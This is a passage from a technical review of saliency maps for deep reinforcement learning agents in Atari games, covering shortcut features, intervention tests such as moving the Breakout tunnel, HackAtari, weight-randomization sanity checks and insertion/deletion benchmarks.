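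A simple example shows why training rewards can't reveal which part an agent uses. Suppose the correct action is a number $x$, which the agent can read from $f$, and that on the training level $g_\theta$ supplies a number $y$ that always equals $x$. Every policy of the form

$$a = \alpha x + (1-\alpha)\,y$$

is then perfect in training, whatever the value of $\alpha$. If $y$ is 0 on a new level, a policy with $\alpha = 1$ still works, one with $\alpha = 0.5$ produces half the correct action, and one with $\alpha = 0$ does nothing. For a simple linear control problem, Song and colleagues proved that ordinary gradient descent can't remove the part of the policy that depends on $g_\theta$. In experiments on a related problem, the gap between training and test performance grew as they added more irrelevant inputs, and shrank when they made the network deeper or wider.

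A saliency map can in principle distinguish these policies, because the one with $\alpha = 1$ doesn't respond to $y$. In practice, somebody must also know that $y$ is unreliable. This is easy to guess if $y$ is a timer, but much harder if $y$ looks like part of the game, such as the opponent's paddle in Pong.

Rosynski and colleagues claimed that one of their Seaquest agents had memorized its policy. The agent stayed at a fixed depth and shot left or right when something approached. Guided backpropagation gave strong gradients on a fish at that depth and almost none on fish elsewhere. They concluded that the agent had learned its behaviour "by heart" and would hardly be able to react if, for example, fish began to swim diagonally.

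This prediction is plausible, but they did not test it. The term "memorized" also seems wrong, because an agent that shoots when a fish approaches is reacting to the screen. Its policy is narrow, and fish at other depths may get little weight because they pose no immediate threat. The map of the value stream is more informative. It highlighted the oxygen bar as the air ran out, although the agent had never learned to surface. The network had evidently learned that low oxygen predicts the end of the game.

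### Shortcuts in recent work

More recent work has tied saliency maps more closely to experiments. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* used custom versions of Pong, so the researchers knew which objects earned reward. One version had a second ball that earned nothing. Agents trained on it gave most of their relevance to the rewarded ball but continued to give some to the unrewarded one. The researchers then ran trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents usually chose the rewarded ball but sometimes chose the other, and swapping the balls' colours did not change their preferences.

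In another version, agents earned points for winning rallies with one ball and for merely returning the other. The maps correctly showed that the agents came to favour the second ball, a preference confirmed by their behaviour in the trials. Three other saliency methods gave the same pattern, so it doesn't seem to be specific to relevance propagation.

The study's third example is weaker. A simulated arm had to press one of four buttons according to a colour on a display. The agent relied mostly on proprioception, its sense of the arm's position, and gave little relevance to the buttons. The researchers suspected overfitting, because the buttons never moved and the agent could learn their positions. When they trained new agents with buttons that shifted at random by 10 centimetres, relevance on the buttons rose significantly.

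This shows that the training task affects which inputs an agent relies on. But the agents with moving buttons scored only −4.5 on average, compared with 76.4 for the original task, so more relevance on the buttons did not mean they had learned to use them well. To show that the original agents had a harmful shortcut, one would need to move the buttons while those agents were playing.

### Training an agent on its own saliency map

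If saliency maps can show that an agent depends on the wrong pixels, they might also help correct the agent during training. Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this, SGQN, in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*. SGQN adds two goals to the usual training of a Q-network.

One goal is that the network should give the same Q-value when it sees only the most salient pixels. SGQN computes a saliency map by guided backpropagation, keeps a preset share of the pixels with the highest scores, and sets the others to 0. If $M$ is the resulting mask and $L_Q$ is the ordinary training error, the new error is

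$$L = L_Q + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - Q(s \odot M,\, a)\big)^2\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the added term. The network can reduce this term by making its Q-values depend less on pixels outside the mask.

The other goal is for the network to predict its own saliency mask from an altered version of the frame. This pushes its early layers to preserve information about the important pixels when the picture changes. Bertoin and colleagues expect the two goals to reinforce each other, because sharper maps make better training targets and better features lead to sharper maps.

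SGQN outperformed the previous best methods on the DeepMind Control Generalization benchmark, in which simulated bodies must perform movements in front of changed or distracting backgrounds. Its advantage was clearest in the hardest settings, and it also learned more efficiently when there were no distractions. This is good evidence that the method helps agents ignore irrelevant backgrounds in control tasks, but it is less clear that it would remove the kind of shortcut found in Sonic.

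SGQN has no independent information about which pixels should matter, and Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that it assumes the early saliency maps are reasonably good. Suppose a network computes a Q-value of 8 by adding 3 from an enemy and 5 from the timer, and the mask keeps only the timer. The Q-value for the masked frame is then 5, so the term SGQN adds to the training error is $(8-5)^2 = 9$. The network can reduce this term to 0 by ignoring the enemy and taking all 8 from the timer. The ordinary training error would not prevent this if the timer predicted reward perfectly on the training levels.

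Altering the frames might help if it made the timer unreadable, but the benefit would then come from the choice of alteration. Song and colleagues black out the scoreboard, which is cruder and requires a person to recognize the bad cue, but ensures that the agent can't use it.

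## Do explanations drawn from saliency maps hold when the game is changed?

An explanation of how an agent plays also implies what the agent will do when the game changes. For example, if a Breakout agent aims at tunnels, it should still aim at a tunnel that a researcher has moved. In a 2020 ICLR paper, Atrey and colleagues tested three explanations this way after surveying 46 claims based on saliency maps and finding almost no such tests.

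| | Gradient maps | Object maps | Perturbation maps | Attention maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 21 | 5 | 11 | 9 |
| Claims that propose an explanation | 19 | 4 | 9 | 8 |
| Claims backed by further evidence | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Annasamy and Sycara made both of the tested claims that came from object maps. Besides adding the pellet in Ms. Pac-Man, they flipped the triangular formation of enemy ships in Space Invaders. The agent kept shooting from the left, as it had in training, and failed to clear the ships. Rupprecht and colleagues (2018) checked the other tested claim, that a Seaquest agent had not learned to surface for air, by watching the agent play, and it mostly died of suffocation.

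The survey covers few papers, and 17 of the 46 claims come from one paper by Yang and colleagues. But excluding that paper only raises the share of tested claims from 7% to 10%.

### A claim that can turn out to be false

Atrey and colleagues describe an agent and its game as a chain of causes. The game's state determines the picture, the network turns the picture into scores for the actions, and the chosen action changes the state. Most saliency methods blur or cover some pixels in the picture while the state stays the same, which can produce a picture that the game would never draw. Atrey and colleagues instead change the state and let the game draw the picture.

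They distinguish three kinds of intervention:

- A distortion changes the pixels but not the state of the game. Blurring a patch is usually a distortion, and so is adding noise too faint for a person to notice.
- A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept that the claim is about. Moving the whole wall of bricks sideways, for example, keeps the tunnel.
- A fat-hand intervention also changes something relevant that the researcher meant to leave alone. Moving the player to a new position, for example, changes its distance from every enemy at once.

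Whether a change to the game preserves a concept depends on the claim being tested. For example, moving the bricks preserves the concept "a tunnel" but not "a tunnel on the left".

Atrey and colleagues also propose a standard form for claims, in which $X$ is a set of concepts, $R$ is a representation and $B$ is a behaviour:

$$X \text{ is salient} \implies \text{the agent has learned } R, \text{ resulting in } B$$

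For the tunnel, $X$ is the bricks, $R$ is the ability to identify a partly complete tunnel, and $B$ is moving the paddle to send the ball towards it. This form makes it easier to see what would count against the claim, such as the agent identifying tunnels but not steering the ball towards them.

The tests used ToyBox, a reimplementation of Breakout, Amidar and Space Invaders. A researcher can pause a ToyBox game, export its state as text, edit it and resume play. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) compared the reimplemented games with the Atari originals by training ten agents with each of three algorithms. The agents' scores and rankings were roughly similar in Breakout and Amidar, but not comparable in Space Invaders, because ToyBox has only the first level.

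### Moving the tunnel

For the Breakout test, Atrey and colleagues trained an agent with A2C and chose a frame in which the saliency map strongly highlighted a tunnel. They shifted the bricks sideways, mirrored the wall, and mirrored the wall together with the ball and paddle. They reasoned that if the agent had learned to identify tunnels, the highlight should stay on the tunnel and be about as strong. Instead, it weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, and neither mirror image preserved the pattern. They concluded that the highlight depended heavily on location.

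The result is a set of example images, with no measurements. Atrey and colleagues also didn't record where the agent sent the ball, so they tested the part of the claim about saliency but not the part about behaviour.

Their prediction assumes that the network responds to a tunnel in the same way wherever it is, but a standard Atari network need not do so. Its convolutional layers apply the same filters everywhere, so shifting the picture roughly shifts their responses. However, the next layer has separate weights for every position on the grid, so a tunnel on the left and one on the right affect the output through different weights. If the agent only ever digs on the left, training does little to teach it about tunnels on the right. Mirroring adds another problem, because a filter that detects the left edge of a gap need not detect the right edge. An agent could therefore aim at one particular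 tunnel and still fail this test.

Tosch and colleagues had already run a test that bears on this possibility. For each brick in the Breakout wall, they removed the rest of its column and measured how long a PPO agent took to hit the remaining brick. An agent that aims at tunnels in general should finish any column quickly. This agent quickly cleared one column near the centre, took somewhat longer over the column to its left and some bricks in the upper left, and took about equally long over the rest. The median times ranged from 17 to 400 steps.

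This is good evidence that the agent had no general skill for finishing tunnels. It might still have aimed at its favourite column, but Tosch and colleagues saw it hit the ball to the same predictable places whatever the wall looked like, which suggests a fixed habit. Measuring how quickly the agent clears that column when the wall is full would help to show whether it was aiming or following a habit.

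### Changing the score

In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the player earns points for each new stretch of track it covers and must avoid five enemies. The saliency maps highlighted the displayed score about as strongly as the player, so Atrey and colleagues hypothesized that the agent used the score to guide its route. This is plausible because Amidar is deterministic, so a given score tends to come up at the same point in each game.

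They altered the displayed score in four ways and recorded the reward and the score's saliency over the first 1,000 steps, averaged over 50 samples. The agent played worse to varying degrees, often because it died early, but the score's saliency changed over time in almost the same way as in the original game. The table shows how strongly the change in reward correlated with the change in saliency.

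| Alteration of the score | Object map | Blur map | Gradient map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset to 0 every 5 to 20 steps | 0.274 | −0.10 | not given |
| Random number every 5 to 20 steps | 0.142 | −0.02 | 0.281 |
| Fixed for the whole game | 0.041 | −0.02 | 0.286 |
| Starts at 3,000 and falls at every step | 0.119 | −0.09 | 0.261 |

Even a correlation of 0.274 accounts for only about 7.5% of the variation. In Atrey and colleagues' table, the object-map correlations are significant for every alteration except the fixed score (p = 0.20), although their text says that all but one were insignificant. The p-values are not very informative anyway, because consecutive steps of a game are not independent measurements. Atrey and colleagues also set the saliency to 0 after the agent died, which could produce some correlation by itself.

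They conclude that saliency does not determine behaviour, which seems right. But the result doesn't show that the map was inaccurate in highlighting the score. If changing only the displayed score makes the agent play worse, the agent must depend on the score, as the map indicated.

There is also no reason to expect saliency to change with the reward. Suppose part of the network's output is 0.01 times the displayed score. A score of 50 adds 0.5 to the output and a score of 3,000 adds 30, which could easily change the agent's action. The derivative is 0.01 in both cases, so a gradient map would look the same. The map shows that the output is sensitive to the score, but not how the agent uses it.

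It remained open whether the agent uses the displayed score to choose its route, because the route can't be determined from the reward. A direct test would display the score the agent normally has at a different junction and check whether it makes the turn it normally makes there.

### Moving the enemies

While watching the maps, Atrey and colleagues had the impression that enemies close to the player were more salient. This suggested that the agent had learned to notice and avoid nearby enemies. They measured the distance and saliency of all five enemies over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, then moved salient enemies closer to the player or further away. If nearby enemies are more salient, the correlation between distance and saliency should be negative.

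| Enemy | Object map, ordinary play | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, ordinary play | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

Atrey and colleagues write that there is clearly no correlation. For object maps in ordinary play, however, enemies 3 and 4 have small but statistically significant correlations. They point in opposite directions, and both vanish when the enemies are moved. (The −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.0298, which would fit the reported p-value of 0.35.)

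The blur maps fit the original impression better. All five correlations in ordinary play are negative and highly significant, although Atrey and colleagues report no correlation here either. After the intervention, only the correlation for enemy 1 is still significant (p = 0.01). For the gradient maps, every intervention result in the table is 0, including the p-values, so those entries probably don't come from a working regression.

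The correlation can also be weak when saliency depends strongly on distance. If distances were spread evenly from 0 to 100 and an enemy were salient exactly when it was closer than 2, the correlation would be only about −0.24, similar to the values for the blur maps. Comparing the saliency of very close enemies with that of all the others would be a better test.

The intervention is also less precise than the observations. The p-values for the object maps imply only about 115 to 150 samples for each of enemies 2 to 5. With so few samples, a true correlation of −0.2 would fail to reach significance more than a third of the time. The results suggest that distance had at most a weak linear effect on saliency, but they don't show that the agent ignored nearby enemies.

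Tosch and colleagues tested avoidance more directly by changing how the enemies move. The enemies follow fixed loops in the normal game, but in other versions they moved by a simple rule, turned at random, or chased the player on sight. When the enemies started close to the player, an A2C agent did surprisingly well only because it could jump over them. Without the jump button, it died quickly in every version except the one with fixed loops. Tosch and colleagues took this as a sign that agents may memorize the enemies' paths instead of learning to avoid enemies.

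This is plausible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. In the version with enemies on fixed loops, they return to their usual places at the next step wherever the researcher puts them, so the agent was never really surrounded. In the other versions, a good player might also die quickly without a jump button.

### When the agent has never seen anything like it

In all these tests, an edited game can also confuse a network so badly that its response reveals little about how it normally plays. Witty, Lee and colleagues studied this problem in Amidar in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They divided game states into those the agent normally reaches, those it could reach by playing differently, and those that are valid but impossible to reach from the normal start.

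An Amidar board with one stretch of track filled in at the start is valid but can't be reached in normal play. It should be slightly easier, because less of the level remains. In Witty and colleagues' example, this change cut a trained agent's reward to about a tenth. In their wider tests, agents mostly stood still when given boards with a few stretches filled in or when started in a random place. Agents trained on these versions from the beginning earned 77% and 90% of the normal reward, so the versions were not much harder to learn.

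In the states where the agent did worst, its last hidden layer produced activations far from any it had produced in training, which may explain the failures. The network also consistently overestimated how much reward it would get. More varied training helped. An agent that began each training game with 50 random moves earned nearly twice as much reward on the edited boards.

A mirrored Breakout wall might be unfamiliar to an agent that always digs on the same side. If the saliency highlight on the tunnel fades when the wall is mirrored, the agent may never have been identifying tunnels, or the network may no longer be working as it does in normal play. A useful control would leave the tunnel in place and make the wall equally unusual, for example by removing a few bricks elsewhere. If the highlight remained after that change but faded when the tunnel was moved, unfamiliarity would be a poor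 explanation for the fading.

Agents can sometimes cope with unfamiliar states. Tosch and colleagues launched the Breakout ball at 72 angles, including many the agent may never have seen. The agent coped with most of them, though its scores varied widely. It failed mainly on horizontal launches, where the ball never reaches the bricks or the paddle, and on some vertical ones, where it kept hitting the ball straight up and down.

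Unfamiliarity with the changed game is also a weaker defence of a general claim about the agent than of a narrow one. If an agent can use a tunnel only in the one place where it always digs, it hasn't learned what people normally mean by "aiming at tunnels". Atrey and colleagues are therefore right that a highlight on one tunnel is not evidence that the agent has a general concept of tunnels. They are also right that similar maps can accompany very different play. Three tests in two games can't support their broader conclusion that saliency maps "cannot be trusted to reflect causal relationships" between concepts and behaviour, but their practical advice to use the maps to form hypotheses and then test them by experiment doesn't depend on that conclusion.

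### Published replies

Huber and colleagues object that Atrey and colleagues inspected maps by eye both to form their hypotheses and to verify them. This criticism is fair for the Breakout test but less fair for the Amidar tests, which measured saliency and, in one case, reward. In response, Huber and colleagues developed automatic measures of whether a map matches the network, but these don't test whether a person has interpreted the map correctly.

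*Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* accepts the criticism and tries to make saliency maps more reliable by averaging them over many frames and checking the results against behaviour. Its recolouring test in Breakout shows that a map can lead to a correct prediction, since the change hurt mainly the DQN-type agents, whose maps gave the bricks the most weight. That prediction was about how much the agents relied on the bricks, while the claims that failed in Atrey and colleagues' tests were about what an agent was trying to do, which a map is much less suited to show.

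### Making the game easier

Witty and colleagues' filled-in track suggests that making a game easier is a useful way to test agents, because any drop in performance can't be blamed on added difficulty. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), in *HackAtari*, applied this idea to real Atari games by overwriting the console's memory during play. The method requires knowing exactly what each memory cell does. In Pong, for example, two cells contain the height of the opponent's paddle, but changing one of them has no effect because the game immediately overwrites it.

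Researchers trained PPO agents on the original games, then tested the agents and a few human players on altered versions. They also trained new agents on those versions.

| Game and change | Agent, original | Agent, altered | New agent, altered | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stops after hitting the ball | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
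| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

In Pong, the agent went from winning easily to losing badly. The new agent's score of 18.1 shows that the altered game is winnable from the same kind of input, so the problem lies in what the original agent had learned. To compare such drops across games, the researchers calculate the change relative to a random player:

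$$\text{performance change} = \frac{M - O}{|O|}$$

Here $O$ is the agent's lead over a random player in the original game, and $M$ is its lead in the modified game. A random player scores −20.1 in the modified Pong. If a random player scores about the same in the original, the result is (7.5 − 36.1)/36.1, or about −0.79, which means the agent lost about 79% of its lead.

Kangaroo is a less convincing example. Punching monkeys earns points, so removing the enemies removes those points. The new agent also scored 0, so PPO may be unable to find the remaining rewards, which lie further up the screen. The drop shows that the original agent had not learned to climb to the joey, which is the aim of the game, but not that it relied on a misleading visual cue.

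Blüml and colleagues repeated the comparison on a larger scale, with 15 games and more than 120 people recruited online. Each person practised a game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and an altered version for 15 minutes each. People improved in 13 games, did slightly worse in Bank Heist, and did clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The agents' scores fell sharply in most games. Even IMPALA, the most robust pixel-based agent, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, although its average over a wider set of altered games was still above human level.

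Colour changes barely affected agents that received a list of objects instead of pixels, but most gameplay changes still hurt their performance. Their failures therefore can't all come from unfamiliar pixels.

The comparison with people probably exaggerates the difference somewhat. People always played the altered version last, so some of their improvement may come from practice. The agents had trained for 200 million frames and in some games had little room to improve. But neither point explains why the agents' scores collapsed.

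Overwriting memory also limits what researchers can change. For example, HackAtari can't move the ladders in Kangaroo because their positions aren't in the console's working memory. JAXtari (spelled JAXAtari in the project's documentation) can move them because its rules are editable. In October 2026, Delfosse and colleagues tested PPO agents on altered versions of 15 JAXtari games and found that performance fell in most cases, sometimes when only an object's appearance had changed.

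JAXtari would also be a good place to repeat the tests on tunnels and enemies, but it doesn't yet include the game modifications they need. Its Breakout options change the colours, paddle size and ball movement but not the brick layout, and it has no modifications for Amidar.

### What a change in play adds to a map

A saliency map can show that an agent's output depends on an object, but not whether the agent would fail without it. Suppose one Pong agent places its paddle halfway between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, while another weights the ball 90% and the opponent's paddle 10%. In ordinary play the opponent's paddle is level with the ball, so both agents return the ball. Saliency maps could highlight the ball and the opponent's paddle for both agents, though with different strengths.

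Suppose the opponent stops 20 pixels above the ball, and the agent's paddle reaches 8 pixels either side of its centre. The first agent aims 10 pixels too high and misses. The second aims 2 pixels too high and still returns the ball. The test therefore shows a difference in play that would be hard to see in the saliency maps.

A falling score alone doesn't identify the cause, because an agent confused by a motionless opponent would also lose. The direction of the misses is more informative. If the agent uses the opponent to locate the ball, it should miss high when the opponent stops too high and low when the opponent stops too low. A confused agent would have no reason to miss in that pattern.

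## Do saliency maps reflect what the network has learned?

When an explanation based on a saliency map fails, either the person misread the map or the map misrepresented the network. Testing the explanation by changing the game doesn't always show which happened, so researchers have also tested the maps themselves, by damaging the network or by checking whether the highlighted pixels drive its output.

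### Replacing the learned weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a test based on the fact that everything a network has learned is in its weights. If a map explains what the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced with random numbers. They randomized the output layer, then the layer below it as well, and so on down to the first layer, drawing a new map after each step. They compared each new map with the original, for example by rank correlation, which is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

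In image classifiers, plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the randomization test. Guided backpropagation failed because its maps barely changed even when every layer was random. Integrated gradients had a mixed result. The signed rank correlation fell to zero almost immediately, but a bird in the picture was still visible in the map after several blocks of layers were randomized, because the method multiplies the gradient by the image.

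Adebayo and colleagues compare the failing maps to the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained network. They use a network with a single layer of 3-by-3 filters followed by ReLU to show why a convolutional network can behave like an edge detector. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the units around it are active. Even with a random filter, the same units are active throughout a flat area, so the gradient is constant there and changes only near an edge.

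The problem may be worse in Atari games than in photographs. Most Atari frames show a few sprites on a flat background, so an edge detector would highlight the ball, the paddle and the enemies, the same objects people expect a competent agent to attend to.

The failure of guided backpropagation weakens the interpretations that Rosynski and colleagues based on it, and is a concern for SGQN, which trains agents using maps from this method. But it doesn't prove that the maps of Rosynski and colleagues' much smaller networks were equally uninformative. Their maps looked different for the value stream that had failed to learn, so in that case the method was sensitive to something in the weights.

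A method that fails the test can't explain what the network learned in training, though it may still reflect the network's architecture. Passing shows much less, because a second method that ranks the pixels in exactly the opposite order would have the same rank correlations and also pass, although at least one of the two must be wrong. Passing also doesn't help to choose between methods. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), every method compared passed a version of the test that randomized all the weights at once.

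*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that a map might also change under randomization because random weights make the network's output less smooth, which adds noise to the gradients. Researchers still draw strong conclusions when a method passes the randomization test. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) treats the low similarity between maps before and after randomization as a sign that the highlighted regions are what the model sees. The low similarity shows only that the maps depend on the weights.

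### The same check on Atari agents

Huber, Limmer and André applied the test to perturbation maps in their benchmark of Atari agents. They trained one DQN on each of four games. The agents played Breakout and Space Invaders very well but Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite badly. For 1,000 states of each game, they compared maps from occlusion, local blur, SARFA, RISE and LIME before and after randomizing the layers.

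Most of the methods depended on the weights about as much as the best gradient methods did in image classifiers. LIME's maps stayed similar when the weights changed on one measure, which compares edges, but probably only because LIME divides a frame into the same patches whatever the weights, so the borders between patches are the same.

The blur maps of Greydanus and colleagues had a more serious problem, because they changed little when the weights of the output layer, which determines the action, were randomized. Replacing the blur with black circles hardly helped, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of all actions together, made the maps depend much more on the weights.

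For example, suppose that hiding the ball lowers two hidden units by (3, 0), and hiding a brick lowers them by (0, 1). There are two actions, with weights (1, 1) and (1, −1). The blur score is half the sum of the squared changes in the outputs, which gives 9 for the ball and 1 for the brick. If the weights become (−1, 1) and (1, 1), the scores stay the same, but hiding the ball now raises the first action's output by 3 instead of lowering it by 3. Hiding the brick still lowers that output by 1. Summing squares over all actions therefore mostly measures how much the hidden layer changed, not how the change affected the decision.

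The benchmark leaves out relevance propagation. Huber and colleagues mention an earlier study that ran the check on one such method for game agents, but they don't give the result. There is some reason to expect the $z^+$ rule to do poorly on it, because the rule's shares are never negative and so each layer averages the relevance it receives from above. Suppose one output layer sends all its relevance to unit A, and a randomized one sends it all to unit B. If A splits its relevance 60:40 between two lower units and B splits it 50:50, the two maps differ by only 10 percentage points. Another layer with the same splits reduces the difference to 1 point.

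The argmax rule avoids this averaging, but the version applied to Atari agents still uses the $z^+$ rule in the fully connected layers. Its maps could therefore depend on the convolutional filters but change little with which action the output layer scores highest.

### Insertion and deletion curves

A more demanding test is whether the pixels that a map ranks highest have the largest effect on the output. An insertion test starts with a fully covered frame and uncovers the most relevant pixels first. A deletion test starts with the full frame and covers pixels in the same order. If the map is right, the output should rise quickly during insertion and fall quickly during deletion. The score is the area under the curve of output against the fraction of pixels changed, which should be large for insertion and small for deletion.

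A hypothetical frame has four equal regions: a ball, a paddle, the score display and empty background. The network gives the chosen action a probability of 0.2 when everything is covered, 0.6 when only the ball is visible, 0.5 when only the paddle is visible, and 0.9 when both are visible. The other two regions have no effect.

| Test and order of regions | Start | After 1 | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 | Area |
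|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion: ball, paddle, score, background | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.74 |
| Insertion: background, score, paddle, ball | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.36 |
| Deletion: ball, paddle, score, background | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.36 |
| Deletion: background, score, paddle, ball | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.74 |

Each step is a quarter of the frame wide, and its height is the average of the values at its two ends. The first area is therefore 0.25 × (0.4 + 0.75 + 0.9 + 0.9), or about 0.74. The correct order gets the higher insertion score and the lower deletion score.

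The choice of what covers the hidden pixels matters. Huber and colleagues ran every insertion test twice, once starting from a black frame and once from random noise. Black is close to the background of most Atari games, so it roughly removes the objects. They left out deletion tests because deletion resembles the way perturbation methods make their maps.

They also had to choose which output to track. A DQN outputs only Q-values, which mix the worth of the state with the worth of the action. Suppose that uncovering the score display raises every action's Q-value from 2 to 12. A curve of the Q-value jumps, although the agent's choice is unaffected. They therefore measured both the Q-value, divided by its value for the complete frame, and an estimate of the advantage:

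$$A(I,a) = q(I,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{a'} q(I,a')$$

In the example, the advantage stays at 0, so a map that ranked the score display first would get credit on only one of the two measures.

### Which method won?

Perturbation methods have many settings, such as patch size and colour. Huber and colleagues tried 4,918 combinations on a small set of states and, for each method, kept the best one that took no more than about three seconds per map. This limit affected the results, because occlusion did much better in tuning with single-pixel patches, which were too slow, than with the 2-by-2 patches they used.

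The final test uncovered 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the frame, in 1,000 states per game. These are the average areas when the covered pixels were black. LIME's column gives results for the best of three ways of dividing the frame into patches, and the last column is for maps of random numbers.

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
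| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 3.08 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 1.01 | 2.83 | 0.53 |
| Breakout, Q-value | 3.16 | 3.04 | 1.97 | 3.39 | 7.48 | 2.13 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 5.65 | 0.58 | 1.53 | 2.40 | 5.12 | 0.51 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | 1.01 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | 1.23 | 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.21 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Breakout, advantage | 0.02 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
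| Frostbite, advantage | 0.59 | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

For Q-values, occlusion and LIME each came first in two games, RISE was usually third, and blur was last in three of the four games. For the advantage, SARFA came first in every game except Breakout, where it came second to LIME. This result fits SARFA's focus on the chosen action.

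With random noise as the cover, the ranking fell apart:

| Game and output | Occlusion | Blur | SARFA | RISE | LIME | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man, Q-value | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| Breakout, Q-value | −0.72 | −1.01 | −3.19 | −0.97 | −0.48 | −2.21 |
| Frostbite, Q-value | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| Space Invaders, Q-value | −0.70 | −0.60 | −0.80 | −0.39 | −0.81 | −1.10 |
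| Ms. Pac-Man, advantage | −0.52 | −0.03 | −0.74 | −0.01 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Breakout, advantage | −0.42 | −1.52 | −0.92 | 0.85 | −0.05 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite, advantage | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders, advantage | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

RISE had the highest Q-value scores in three games, but random maps beat every other method in Ms. Pac-Man and Frostbite. Random maps also beat every other method on advantage scores in Frostbite and Space Invaders.

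A follow-up test suggests why. When Huber and colleagues changed the occlusion patch from black to grey, its Q-value score under noise rose from 0.54 to 2.98 in Ms. Pac-Man and from 0.56 to 3.54 in Frostbite. Its scores under black fell from 3.08 to 0.32 and from 5.65 to 0.50, slightly below those of random maps. SARFA changed in the same way when it used blur instead of black circles. The agents and frames were the same throughout, so most of what the test rewards is a match between the perturbation that makes the map and the one that grades it. (Grey may match noise because the noise averages out to mid-grey across a filter.)

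Huber and colleagues conclude that no method answers the general question of what was most relevant to a decision. More narrowly, black occlusion in Ms. Pac-Man shows which objects' presence affected the agent's estimate of the state, and SARFA with black circles shows which objects' presence affected its choice of action. This seems the right reading of the tables, though the ranking of methods rests on a single agent per game.

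### Scores on frames that no game would show

The Q-value curves end at 1 because the last frame is the complete one. An area of 5.65 in Frostbite therefore means that partly covered frames got, on average, more than five times the Q-value of the real frame. A map that scores this high has identified pixels that greatly inflate the Q-value, which doesn't show that those pixels produce the network's normal estimate. The negative areas come from agents that give very low values to frames full of noise. In both cases, the network is responding to frames that were not part of its training.

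The insertion test also gives higher scores to signed maps, which distinguish regions that raise the value from regions that lower it. Suppose a Q-value is 2 for an empty screen, a prize adds 6 and an enemy subtracts 4, so the real frame is worth 4. With a signed map, the test reveals the prize first, then two empty regions and finally the enemy. The curve, as a share of the real value, is 0.5, 2, 2, 2, 1, with an area of 1.69. With a map that ranks regions by the size of their effect, the test reveals the enemy second, and the curve is 0.5, 2, 1, 1, 1, with an area of 1.19. This map scores worse even though it correctly ranks both objects above empty space. The blur score is squared and so has no sign, which may explain part of its poor results.

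### VisionMask's scores

Zuo and colleagues compared VisionMask with five other methods in six environments, including three Atari games. One of the five, Explainer, is a learned-mask method for image classifiers. The table gives areas as percentages for the probability of the chosen action.

| Method | Enduro, deletion | Enduro, insertion | Seaquest, deletion | Seaquest, insertion | Ms. Pac-Man, deletion | Ms. Pac-Man, insertion |
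|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 36.3 | 38.0 | 14.3 | 21.4 | 32.7 | 37.7 |
| RISE | 37.6 | 39.1 | 8.1 | 29.0 | 26.2 | 45.7 |
| Blur | 34.6 | 33.3 | 14.4 | 7.9 | 39.1 | 14.2 |
| SARFA | 33.3 | 33.4 | 7.6 | 8.7 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Explainer | 34.2 | 33.1 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 19.6 | 59.2 |
| VisionMask | 32.9 | 41.2 | 6.4 | 34.3 | 17.0 | 62.8 |

VisionMask had the best score in every column, though sometimes by less than a point. Its largest lead was in Super Mario Bros., with an insertion score of 67.6 against 49.0 for Explainer. But these scores also depend on the fill-in. When Zuo and colleagues used black instead of the game's background as the fill-in, VisionMask's insertion score fell to 51.7, while its deletion score improved from 20.4 to 16.8.

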